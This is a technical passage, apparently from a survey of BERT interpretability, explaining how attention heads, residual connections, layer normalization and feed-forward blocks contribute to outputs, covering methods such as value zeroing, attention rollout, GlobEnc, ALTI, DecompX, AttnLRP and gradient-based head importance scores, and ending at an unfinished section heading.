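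This formula is exact for the given input, but it doesn't show what would happen if a term were missing. For example, with two-number vectors, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the terms $a = (4, 0)$ and $b = (0, 2)$ add up to $(4, 2)$, which has mean 3 and standard deviation 1, so the output is $(1, -1)$. The formula assigns $(2, -2)$ to $a$ and $(-1, 1)$ to $b$, which sum to the output. Without $b$, the standard deviation rises to 2, and the output is still $(1, -1)$. The formula therefore assigns $b$ a nonzero contribution even though removing it wouldn't change the output. The example is extreme, since any two unequal numbers normalize to 1 and -1, but removing a term also rescales the others in BERT's 768-number vectors.

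Kobayashi and colleagues then grouped the terms by origin. Let $c_i$ be everything that reaches position $i$ from other positions, and $p_i$ everything that comes from position $i$ itself, through the residual connection or through attention to itself. The mixing ratio is

$$r_i = \frac{\|c_i\|}{\|c_i\| + \|p_i\|}$$

For BERT-base on Wikipedia text, the average depends heavily on how much of the block the measurement includes:

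| Included in the measurement | Average share from other tokens |
|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% |
| Weighted vectors | 85.2% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to supply half | 48.6% |
| Weighted vectors and the residual connection | 22.3% |
| Weighted vectors, the residual connection and layer normalization | 18.8% |

The big drop comes from the residual connection, because the old vector it adds is much longer than the heads' combined output. The heads' matrices tend to shrink vectors, and large attention weights often fall on short vectors. The learned scale $\gamma$ then reduces the heads' share a little further.

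The mixing ratio is stable, averaging 17.5% across 25 BERT-base models trained from different random seeds, 18.3% on MNLI and 18.5% on SST-2. Models with fewer layers mix more in each layer. The two-layer BERT-tiny averages 37.3%, compared with 14.9% for the 24-layer BERT-large. Within BERT-base, mixing generally declines with depth, except at masked positions, where the ratio is 19% to 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15% to 20% overall in those layers. This makes sense because a masked position can only get information about its missing word from other positions.

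Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that low mixing explains why researchers can disable many heads without hurting accuracy. This is plausible but probably only part of the explanation, because mixing accumulates across layers. If each layer kept 81.2% of a vector and the shares simply multiplied, only about 8% would remain after 12 layers. Vector lengths don't combine this simply, but the calculation shows that modest mixing in each layer can still produce heavily mixed vectors by the end.

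The 81.2% is not directly comparable with the 30.6% that Brunner and colleagues found a token keeps after one layer, using a gradient measure. Their measure includes the feed-forward block and counts the influence of every other token separately, so opposing influences can't cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues also object that a gradient doesn't account for the size of the incoming vector.

### What the feed-forward block changes

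The feed-forward block can strengthen or weaken the contributions from "acting" and other words that are already in the vector at "superb", but it can't bring in anything new from another word.

Its GELU function is nonlinear, so fixing one number is not enough to turn it into a sum. In *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) used integrated gradients for this step. The method averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, here zero, to the actual value. Suppose one of the block's 3,072 hidden units receives amounts $a_1, \ldots, a_n$ from the different words, with total $s$. Integrated gradients then reduce to a simple rule:

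$$\text{credit}_j = a_j \int_0^1 \text{GELU}'(\lambda s)\, d\lambda = \frac{a_j}{s}\,\text{GELU}(s)$$

Each word gets the same share of the unit's output as it had of the input. If "acting" contributes 3 and "the" contributes -1, the input is 2 and the output is about 1.95, of which "acting" gets 2.93 and "the" gets -0.98. These credits add up exactly to the unit's output, so the layer's output can be written as a sum over words plus a bias term. Other rules whose credits also add up exactly would divide the output differently.

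To measure what each component changes, Kobayashi and colleagues tabulated how much every token contributes to every other, before and after the component. The component's score is one minus the rank correlation between the two tables, so 0 means the ranking is the same. In BERT-base, the feed-forward network scores 0.21 on average, with the largest changes in layers 3 and 9 to 11. The layer normalization after it averages 0.27 and changes the ranking most in layers 10 and 11.

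One of the researchers hand-sorted the 50 word pairs that each layer amplified most. In early layers, the pairs were often parts of the same word or expression, such as "soap" and "opera" in layer 1. Layer 11's pairs included two occurrences of "highway". Simple co-occurrence doesn't explain the amplification, because the correlation between them is only 0.06 to 0.14.

The rest of the layer undoes much of the feed-forward network's change. In most layers, the residual connection adds back a vector more than twice as long as the network's output. Layer normalization then undoes more of the change, because the network's largest outputs fall in a few of the 768 dimensions, where the learned scale $\gamma$ tends to be small. Leaving out the 1% of dimensions with the smallest $\gamma$ (about eight) reduces the network's average score from 0.21 to 0.09.

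Kobayashi and colleagues see this cancellation as a sign of redundant processing. But the measurements cover only how much each word contributes. A feed-forward block could completely change what a vector represents while leaving every word's share the same, so these results don't show that BERT doesn't need the block.

### Deleting one word's value vector

Value zeroing avoids splitting the layer into a sum. Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, score the effect of word $j$ on position $i$ in three steps. They set the value vector of $j$ to zero in every head of the layer, recompute the layer's output at $i$, and measure how far the output has turned:

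$$C_{i,j} = 1 - \cos\left(y_i^{\text{without } j},\; y_i\right)$$

They don't change the queries and keys, so the attention weights stay the same. Deleting the whole word would also change the weights, and the score would then combine two effects. The calculation runs through the rest of the layer, including the feed-forward block and both normalizations. It would give $b$ in the two-number example a score of zero, because the standard deviation is not held fixed.

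Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". They masked the verb and checked how much of the score each method assigned to "pictures". BERT chose the correct form in 96% of their examples, so it must have had information about which form was correct.

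Raw attention weights picked out these cue words less well than random scores did. Weighted vector lengths did much better, but adding the residual connection and layer normalization to the measure made the cue words look almost irrelevant. In every layer, value zeroing highlighted them more strongly than the other measures of mixing did. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring, because each position's scores must sum to 1. When a measure includes the residual connection, most of that total goes to the masked position itself. Value zeroing leaves the residual connection intact, so it gives the position's own previous vector a low score.

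Mohebbi and colleagues make a related objection to the mixing ratio. The residual vector entering layer 8 already contains context from seven earlier layers, so counting all of it as the word's "own" information understates the role of context. I think the objection is right, but the ratio can still be right as a description of a single layer. Layer 8 may change the vector at "superb" only slightly, and most of that change may come from "acting".

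They also tested faithfulness by blanking out input words one at a time and measuring how far the probability of the correct form fell. To compare the methods with these drops, they multiplied the score tables of all 12 layers together, which adds assumptions. Value zeroing's scores had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the drops in pre-trained BERT and 0.31 after fine-tuning. The correlations were 0.19 and 0.14 for weighted lengths, and -0.08 and -0.17 for the version with the residual connection and layer normalization. Value zeroing did best, but 0.31 is a weak correlation. As with removing heads, value zeroing can also miss information that two words both supply.

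### Why attention collects on uninformative tokens

Researchers now use the term "attention sink" for a token that attracts heavy attention regardless of its content. Text-generating models have sinks too, usually at the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues on a 15-billion-parameter model, in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers and 83% in one layer.

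A likely cause is the softmax. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add can't set them all to zero. It can only keep its output small by putting most of the weight on tokens with short value vectors. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found this pattern in a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI and connected it to a few activations that are far larger than the rest. In the feed-forward outputs of layers 10 and 11, more than 97% of these outliers occur at [SEP], full stops and commas.

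Their explanation is that a softmax never outputs exactly zero. To push the weights on all other tokens close to zero, the raw score for [SEP] has to be far above the others, and training keeps widening the gap. Layer normalization shrinks large values, so the feed-forward block in the previous layer has to produce even larger ones.

Bondarenko and colleagues tested this by pre-training BERT-base again with heads that can output nothing. One version replaces each attention weight $p$ with $1.03p - 0.03$ and sets negative results to zero, so any weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. Another keeps the softmax but gives each head a learned gate that can reduce its output towards zero.

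| Version of BERT-base | Perplexity (lower is better) | Largest activation | Perplexity after rounding to 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.41 | 20 | 4.55 |
| Gated heads | 4.45 | 39 | 4.65 |

Both changes removed most of the extreme values without raising perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts masked words. This is strong evidence that the outliers come from heads with no direct way to do nothing. Removing the outliers also matters in practice, because rounding a model's numbers to 8 bits reduces the computing resources it needs but ruined the ordinary version.

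For some tasks, softmax attention can't avoid a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved this for a task in which the model must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer model attended to ordinary tokens at the positions where it should output zero, their value vectors would have to be almost zero, and the model couldn't output their average at the trigger. Nearly all the attention at those positions must therefore go to the uninformative first token, the sink. In models with several layers, at least one layer must form a sink at some position. With ReLU in place of softmax, the model can solve the task without a sink, because ReLU can output zeros.

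The trigger task resembles what head 8-10 does in BERT, where a direct object acts as the trigger and [SEP] receives the attention otherwise. The proof covers models in which words can't attend to later words, so it doesn't strictly apply to BERT, but BERT's attention weights must also sum to 1. Results from much larger models are consistent with the proof. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no attention sink when a gate could suppress the attention output.

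Sinks may also be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks keep a model from mixing its tokens' vectors too much. This fits the softmax explanation, since a head that adds almost nothing also does little mixing.

The sink is usually the first token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) attributes this to the rule that text-generating models attend only to earlier positions. Every later token can therefore attend to the first one, which receives nothing from the others. BERT has no such rule, so this can't explain its attention to [SEP].

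Diffusion language models are a closer comparison, because they fill in text over several steps and attend in both directions. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), their sinks move from step to step and often fall on mask tokens or spaces. The sink token also consistently has the smallest vector. A short vector therefore seems to matter more than a fixed position.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (November 2026) reports a first-token sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no softmax attention. Ran-Milo cites earlier work that found no sinks in Mamba-based models, but the disagreement may be partly about definitions, since the new analysis relies on an attention-like table reconstructed from the model's calculations. If the finding holds up, softmax can't be the only cause of first-token sinks.

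The other complication is that some sinks may carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) presents evidence that, in models combining images and text, the sink encodes global information that affects the output. This resembles the summary explanation that Clark and colleagues rejected for [SEP]. In BERT's middle layers, the no-op explanation still has better support, because [SEP] takes in little from the surrounding text and heads shrink the vector it supplies.

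## Dividing the final output among all the components

BERT's classifier reads only the final [CLS] vector, so a full account of a decision has to follow each contribution through every later layer. Part of this account can be exact. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, showed that the final vector at any position is the sum of four terms, one each from the input embedding, the attention heads combined, the feed-forward blocks combined, and the biases, which are constant vectors learned alongside the weight matrices.

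### Deriving the four terms

The derivation splits layer normalization much as Kobayashi and colleagues did, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ held at their recorded values. For a block with input $x$ and output $S$, this gives the old vector, the block's contribution and an offset:

$$\text{LN}(x + S) = D \odot x + D \odot S + (\beta - \mu D), \qquad D = \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

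The next block takes the whole result as its $x$, multiplies it by its own $D$, and adds its own output and offset. By the end of layer 12, each contribution has therefore been multiplied by the $D$ of every normalization it passed through.

BERT has 25 normalizations. Number 0 follows the embeddings, number $2l-1$ follows the attention block of layer $l$, and number $2l$ follows its feed-forward block. Let $P_k$ be the product of the factors from $D_k$ to $D_{24}$. The final vector $e$ is then

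$$e = i + h + f + c$$

$$i = P_0 \odot x_0, \qquad h = \sum_{l=1}^{12} P_{2l-1} \odot A_l, \qquad f = \sum_{l=1}^{12} P_{2l} \odot F_l$$

Here $x_0$ is the input embedding, and $A_l$ and $F_l$ are the outputs of layer $l$'s two blocks without their output biases. The last term, $c$, collects all the offsets. It includes the heads' value biases because attention weights sum to 1, so each head adds its full value bias wherever it attends. When Mickus and colleagues computed the four terms for real sentences, the sum matched BERT's actual vectors to within $10^{-7}$.

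The split is exact but not unique. Kobayashi and colleagues subtract each term's mean from that term, while Mickus and colleagues put all the means into $c$. The two conventions produce different terms with the same total.

### How much each term supplies

To turn four vectors into four shares, Mickus and colleagues take the dot product of each term $t$ with the output and divide by the output's squared length:

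$$\text{share}(t) = \frac{e \cdot t}{\|e\|^2}$$

The shares sum to 1 because the dot products of the terms with the output $e$ add up to $e \cdot e$. A term that points against the output gets a negative share, and a term at right angles to it gets zero, regardless of its length.

For example, an output of $(3, 4)$ has a squared length of 25. The last column of the table includes a classifier, which the shares leave out. The classifier computes a logit by taking the dot product of the vector and the weights $(1, -1)$.

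| Term | Vector | Dot product with (3, 4) | Share | Part of the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Attention | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.16 | -1 |
| Feed-forward | (2, 2) | 14 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Biases | (0, 1) | 4 | 0.16 | -1 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 25 | 1.00 | -1 |

The feed-forward term makes up more than half of the output vector but contributes nothing to the logit. A large share therefore shows that a component shaped the output vector, but not that it influenced the decision.

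Mickus and colleagues measured the shares in pre-trained BERT-base on 10,000 sentences from European Parliament debates. The input term dominates in the first layers but falls to 0.045 by the last. The attention term does not average above 0.3 in any layer, while the feed-forward term is 0.4 or more in most layers. Part of this difference comes from the order of the blocks, because a feed-forward output passes through one fewer normalization than the attention output of the same layer.

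The biases make up a surprisingly large share of the final vector, 23%, and are the largest term in layer 11. The bias term depends on the sentence only through the recorded means and standard deviations, so 50 numbers are enough to specify all 768 of its entries. Almost a quarter of BERT's output is therefore close to a fixed offset, which pushes the vectors for all inputs towards the same region.

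The offset is still useful. Mickus and colleagues gave BERT's own output layer different combinations of terms and had it predict masked words. It got 1.4% right from the feed-forward term alone, 48.8% with the offset added, and 57.3% from the full vector. A new linear classifier trained on the feed-forward term alone reached 53.8%. The feed-forward term therefore contains the information needed for these predictions, but BERT's output layer can use it only together with the offset.

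The term that matters most also depends on the task. A probe for identifying which sense of an ambiguous word a sentence uses reached 66.7% when trained on the attention term, 64.6% on the feed-forward term, and just under 66% on the whole vector. Always choosing the most common sense gives 57%.

### What an exact sum leaves unexplained

Mickus and colleagues warn that the terms are not independent. Each factor $D$ depends on everything added before it, and each feed-forward block computes its output from a vector that the heads have already changed. If a head moves information about "acting" to the position of "superb" and a feed-forward block responds to the pair, the whole response is attributed to the feed-forward term.

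This would matter less if the feed-forward blocks were nearly linear, because one could then attribute their outputs to the heads and embeddings that supplied the inputs. Mickus and colleagues tested this by fitting the best linear map from each block's inputs to its outputs. The maps left 30% to 60% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer.

They also ask whether research on attention can explain transformers if attention accounts for only 30% of the vector. The low share is weak evidence for that doubt, because feed-forward blocks don't move information between positions. Everything the final [CLS] vector contains about a film review reached that position through an attention head, whichever term of the decomposition it is counted under.

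These shares also come from one released model, so they may not generalize. Mickus and Vázquez (2023), in *Why bother with geometry?*, applied a similar sum to the decoders of translation models, the parts that write the translation. They measured each term's length and direction relative to the full vector. The measurements tracked a model's overall quality well but were less informative about individual sentences. Three Russian-to-English models that differed only in random seed could differ more from each other than from models trained on other sets of languages. BERT's 23% may therefore be partly due to chance in its training run.

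### Carrying credit back to the words

The four terms divide the output by the kind of block that produced each part, but they can't be used to trace a part to specific input words, because by the middle layers every position contains information from a mix of words.

Attention rollout was an early way to trace the mixture. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, average the attention tables of all the heads in a layer and assume that the residual connection supplies half of each new vector. They then multiply the resulting tables across layers:

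$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,\bar{A}_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_{12}\,\hat{A}_{11} \cdots \hat{A}_1$$

The multiplication adds up all the paths from a word to the output. Suppose a two-layer model reads only [CLS] and "superb". In layer 1, after the adjustment for the residual connection, [CLS] takes 0.3 from "superb", and "superb" keeps 0.9 of itself. In layer 2, [CLS] keeps 0.6 of itself and takes 0.4 from "superb". The credit for "superb" is $0.6 \times 0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.54$. The first product is the path through [CLS], and the second is the path through the position of "superb".

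Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer encoder that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and measured the change in the model's prediction. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.71 with rollout scores, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention weights. But on DistilBERT, a compressed BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, the correlation between rollout and gradient-based importance was only 0.13, hardly better than the 0.09 for raw weights. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because rollout simplifies a great deal.

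Rollout inherits the problem with [SEP], which gets heavy attention but supplies short vectors. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, therefore replaced the attention weights with the lengths of the vectors that each layer actually passes on, and then multiplied the tables as before. They compared each version with gradient-based importance in BERT-base fine-tuned on SST-2:

| Table multiplied across layers | Rank correlation with gradients |
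|---|---|
| Attention weights, with half for the residual connection | -0.24 |
| Vector lengths | 0.44 |
| Vector lengths with the actual residual connection | 0.73 |
| The same, with the first layer normalization | -0.21 |
| The same, with both layer normalizations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 |

Extending the analysis only partway through a layer can give worse results than stopping earlier. The version that includes the first normalization but not the second also made the relevant words look unimportant in Mohebbi and colleagues' tests. GlobEnc still leaves out the feed-forward block, and its agreement with gradients does not show that either method is faithful.

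ALTI changes how each layer measures a contribution. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, point out that length ignores direction, and that a few of BERT's dimensions have such large values that squaring them swamps the rest. They measure instead how close a word's vector $T_j$ is to the attention block's whole output $y$, by adding up the absolute differences:

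$$c_j \propto \max\big(0,\; \|y\|_1 - \|y - T_j\|_1\big)$$

For an output of $(3, 4)$ that is the sum of $(4, 4)$, $(1, 2)$ and $(-2, -2)$, ALTI gives shares of 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Ranking by length would put the last vector second, even though it points away from the output. But ALTI's zero doesn't show that this vector cancelled part of the others.

Rollout, GlobEnc and ALTI all reduce each vector to a single number before going on to the next layer, which loses information. Suppose that after layer 1 the vector at "superb" is $(1, 2)$, of which "acting" supplied $(1, 0)$ and "the" supplied $(0, 2)$. Measured by length, "the" gets two thirds of the credit. If a head in layer 2 reads only the first number, everything it carries to [CLS] came from "acting", but multiplying the tables still credits two thirds of it to "the".

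Rollout is still used because it is simple. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) applies it to transformers that predict a single number from a set of features. It defines rollout scores as propagation through attention, not as how the model's internal vectors evolve.

### DecompX, step by step

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) avoids the loss by keeping the vectors. It writes the vector at each position as a sum of parts, one for each input token, and sends every part through the whole model separately. Let $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ be the part of the vector at position $i$ that came from token $k$. At the start, each position's vector comes entirely from its own token.

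In an attention block, the parts follow the same routes as the full vectors, with the attention weights that BERT actually used:

$$z_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \sum_j \alpha^h_{i,j}\; x_{j \leftarrow k}\, W^{V}_h W^O_h$$

The sum over $j$ includes what token $k$ had already contributed to every position. If information from "acting" reached the position of "superb" in layer 4 and a head in layer 9 attends from [CLS] to "superb", some of that head's output counts as coming from "acting".

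Because the biases don't belong to any token, DecompX divides each one among the tokens in proportion to the absolute dot product between the bias and the token's part, so parts that are longer and better aligned with the bias get a larger share. It then adds $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ to $z_{i \leftarrow k}$ for the residual connection and splits the layer normalization as before, holding its standard deviation fixed.

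For the feed-forward block, DecompX replaces the curve of the GELU function with a straight line. The line runs from the origin through the point that the unit actually reached, so a unit with input $s$ has the slope

$$\theta = \frac{\text{GELU}(s)}{s}$$

DecompX multiplies each token's part of the input by $\theta$. This is the same division that Kobayashi and colleagues derived with integrated gradients, so the parts still add up exactly to the unit's output.

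The line can poorly predict what would happen if a part were missing. Suppose "superb" contributes 3 to a unit's input and "thin" contributes -4. The input is -1, the output is about -0.16, and the slope is 0.16, so "thin" gets a credit of -0.63. Without "thin", the output would be 3.00, an increase of about 3.15, which is five times the size of the credit.

After layer 12, DecompX sends the parts of the [CLS] vector through the classifier. It treats the tanh in the pooler like GELU, with a line through the origin, and multiplies by the final weights. Every token then has a score for every class $c$, and the scores add up to the logit:

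$$y_c = \sum_k y_{c \leftarrow k}$$

The scores can be positive or negative. In "the plot is thin but the acting is superb", a token can have a positive score for the class "positive" and a negative score for the class "negative". GlobEnc and ALTI instead give each token one unsigned score, which is the same for every class.

### Testing the scores by masking words

If the scores are faithful, hiding the highest-scoring words should change the prediction more than hiding others. Modarressi and colleagues measure this with the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). They replace the top $K$% of tokens with mask tokens and average the fall in the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

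$$\text{AOPC}(K) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Big( p(\hat{y} \mid x_n) - p(\hat{y} \mid \tilde{x}_n^{(K)}) \Big)$$

If the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.30, the example contributes 0.65. Averaged over different values of $K$, the results for fine-tuned BERT-base were:

| Method | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 |
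| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 |

The opposite test, keeping the top-ranked words and masking the rest, gave a similar result. With only the top 10% of tokens left, SST-2 accuracy fell by 2.64 points from 92.89%. With the best gradient-based ranking, it fell by 15.6 points.

Leaving out parts of DecompX shows which ones account for its lead. On SST-2, omitting the classifier lowers the score most, from 0.627 to 0.288. Omitting the feed-forward blocks lowers it to 0.494. Omitting the biases raises it slightly, to 0.635, but the attributions no longer add up to the logit.

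Without the classifier, DecompX does worse than ALTI on this test. Much of its lead on SST-2 seems to come from distinguishing words that count for the predicted class from those that count against it. The comparison with integrated gradients is therefore less fair than it looks, because Modarressi and colleagues reduced each token's gradient vector to its length, which discards the sign. Masking a word that counted against the prediction can raise the probability instead of lowering it. A signed version of integrated gradients might close some of the gap.

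AOPC has weaknesses of its own because masking produces sentences unlike those in the model's fine-tuning data. Modarressi and colleagues replace words with mask tokens instead of deleting them because BERT's pre-training included mask tokens, but only about 12% of the tokens in pre-training were masks. If a model tends to label heavily masked reviews as negative, the probability of "positive" will fall no matter which words are masked. Ferrando and colleagues cite evidence that such unnatural inputs favour explanation methods that also alter the input. DecompX and ALTI don't alter the input, so this particular bias can't explain their results.

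AOPC values are also hard to compare between models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) searched for the best and worst possible order in which to mask the words of each input. On the same dataset, the highest achievable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. The paper illustrates why with two models that each add up four inputs, one with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the other with weights 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The weights explain both models perfectly, but removing inputs in the ideal order scores 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, because the second relies mostly on one input. DecompX's higher score on MNLI than on SST-2 therefore doesn't show that it explains MNLI better. Comparing methods within one column of the table is safer.

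The choice of test can change which method looks best. Value zeroing outperformed other methods when Mohebbi and colleagues blanked out one word at a time, but it did poorly when Modarressi and colleagues masked many words in RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Modarressi and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to rollout, which value zeroing needs to combine layers, and to the one-word test. In "The movie was great and amusing", removing either adjective alone may change nothing, so that test would make both look unimportant. The two groups also used different tasks, so the disagreement is not settled.

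*FrugalPrompt* (2025) uses token scores from GlobEnc and DecompX to choose which tokens to keep when shortening prompts for large language models.

### A score for each head and class

DecompX adds up the twelve heads in each layer, but its equations don't require this. To score the heads of layer 9, one can divide the vector at each position into thirteen parts, one for each head's output and one for the vector that arrives through the residual connection. Each part then goes through the rest of the model and the classifier exactly as a token's part would. With the biases shared out among the parts, the result is

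$$y_c = y_{c \leftarrow \text{residual}} + \sum_{h=1}^{12} y_{c \leftarrow h}$$

On MNLI, head 9-6 would get three scores, one each for entailment, contradiction and neutral. A head could raise two of the logits and lower the third.

These scores lie between the direct and total effects. A head in layer 4 that writes only to the position of "superb" gets credit if a later head copies that output to [CLS], but not for changing where later heads attend.

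Within one layer, the thirteen scores add up to the logit. But scores from different layers overlap, so adding up the scores of all 144 heads counts some contributions more than once. Suppose a head in layer 9 contributes 0.8 to a logit, and 0.5 of this comes from content that a head in layer 4 brought to the position the layer 9 head reads. The layer 4 head scores 0.5 and the layer 9 head scores 0.8, although together they account for only 0.8. Splitting the attention term $h$ of Mickus and colleagues by head avoids this overlap, because it credits each piece only to the last component that wrote it.

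*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies the thirteen-part idea to text-generating models, giving each head a score for each possible next word. In Llama-2-7B, switching off the highest-scoring heads made accuracy fall more sharply than switching off heads chosen by the length of their output vectors or by a gradient-based estimate. This was tested on recalling facts and on working out who receives something in a sentence.

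DePass also replaces the line through the origin, dividing each feed-forward unit's output according to a softmax over the parts' inputs to that unit. For a unit that receives 3 from "acting" and -1 from "the", DePass credits about 1.92 to "acting" and 0.04 to "the", whereas DecompX credits 2.93 and -0.98. Both methods divide up the unit's whole output, but the softmax gives some credit even to a part that supplies nothing to the unit.

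### What fixed attention weights hide

DecompX and DePass take the attention weights as given. They trace what each head carried, but they don't explain why it attended where it did.

Suppose a head updates [CLS] with a weight of 0.9 on "superb" and 0.1 on "thin". At full weight, the two words would add 2 and -2 to the "positive" logit, so the head adds $0.9 \times 2 - 0.1 \times 2 = 1.6$. Suppose also that the two weights would be equal without the word "but". Deleting "but" would then reduce the head's contribution to 0, yet DecompX attributes none of the 1.6 to "but". It would also attribute nothing to an earlier head whose only role is to change later queries or keys.

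Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, test how much this matters by comparing two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the logit and passes credit backwards. Standard LRP uses rules much like those of DecompX and holds the attention weights fixed. AttnLRP splits the credit for each product of an attention weight and a value equally between the two, and passes the weight's half back to the queries and keys.

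The task is to explain why a model prefers a singular or a plural verb in real sentences. Arras and colleagues check how highly each method ranks the verb's subject. They use the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the subject comes first, 0.5 when it comes second, and so on.

| Model | LRP (weights fixed) | AttnLRP | Length of the gradient | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
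| BERT-base | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.326 |

In both BERT models, sending credit through the queries and keys helps, which suggests that treating the attention weights as fixed misses something. In GPT-2, keeping the weights fixed works better, and Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why. The equal split is also only a convention. For BERT-base, the plain gradient does slightly better than either version of LRP, even though it doesn't divide up the logit.

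The test assumes that a good explanation points to the grammatical subject. This is reasonable for verb agreement, but BERT could also use other clues, such as "these" before a plural noun. If it does, a faithful method would have to rank those clues highly. The results are therefore better evidence that the choice of rule matters than that AttnLRP is more faithful.

Arras and colleagues also tested ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI that can score individual heads and performed best on GPT-2. They did not run it on BERT because adapting it to BERT's masked-word prediction and its normalization after each residual addition would have required a substantial redesign. A low score from DecompX or LRP thus does not rule out that an early head in BERT affected where later heads attended. Testing for that effect requires a method that lets the attention weights change.

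## Scoring heads by gradients

A gradient measures how strongly a model's output responds to a tiny change in one of its internal values when all later values can change too. If a head in layer 4 affects where a head in layer 9 attends, the gradient includes that effect, which DecompX leaves out. But a gradient describes only tiny changes, and researchers usually want to know what would happen if the head were removed.

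### A switch on every head

Michel and colleagues multiply each head's output by a switch $\xi_h$:

$$\text{Attn}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{12} \xi_h\, \text{head}^h_i + b^O$$

BERT works normally when every switch is at 1, and setting a switch to 0 removes its head. A head's importance score measures how much the loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes for a small change in its switch. For a classifier, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class.

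The switch scales the head's output at every position at once, so the chain rule gives a sum over positions:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = \sum_i \text{head}^h_i \cdot g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\, \text{Attn}_i}$$

This is the head's output times the gradient. Suppose a head adds only the vector $(2, 1)$ at [CLS], where the gradient is $(-0.3, 0.1)$. The derivative is $-0.5$, so turning the switch up by 1% would lower the loss by about 0.005. The score is the average absolute value of this derivative over the data:

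$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \sum_i \text{head}^h_i \cdot g_i \right|$$

The gradient score takes little compute because $g_i$ doesn't depend on the head. The outputs of the twelve heads in a layer are added together, so the heads share the same $g_i$, and the only separate calculation for each head is its dot product with $g_i$. A forward pass gives the head outputs. A backward pass, which training also uses, works from the loss back towards the input and gives $g_i$ for all 12 layers. One pass of each kind therefore scores all 144 heads on an example. Scoring them on 200 examples takes 200 forward and 200 backward passes, while removing the heads one at a time would take 28,800 forward passes.

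Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because large positive and negative derivatives on different examples would otherwise cancel. The absolute value is also needed because changing the switch has the same effect as scaling the head's output matrix $W^O_h$, which training has already adjusted. At a minimum of the training loss, slightly scaling any matrix cannot reduce the loss, so the signed derivative averages to zero for every head. Fine-tuning rarely reaches an exact minimum, but signed averages would still be a poor way to rank heads by importance.

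The absolute value has to be taken before averaging over examples. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) applies the score to transformers that read tables, but seems to take the absolute value only after summing over a batch, which would let opposite effects within the batch cancel. Even when the absolute value is taken first, a head that raises the loss can score as high as one that lowers it.

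Michel and colleagues then divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores in its layer. If a layer's twelve heads are equally important, each gets 0.29 after this step, however much the layer matters. The adjusted scores can therefore rank heads within layer 9, but they can't show whether layer 9 matters more than layer 3.

This score differs from the size of the gradient for a head's weights, though the two are easy to confuse. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026), for example, cites Michel and colleagues when it describes gradient magnitude as a common basis for pruning. If we double a head's value vectors and halve its output matrix, BERT's outputs don't change, but the gradient for the value matrix halves and the gradient for the output matrix doubles. The switch score stays the same because neither the head's output nor $g_i$ changes.

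*Same Function, Different Gradients* (November 2026) compared head rankings before and after a rescaling that left the model's function unchanged, in 66 tests on attention layers. A median of only one of the three heads with the largest raw gradients stayed in the top three. When heads were ranked by ablation, the top three stayed the same in every test.

### Flat gradients

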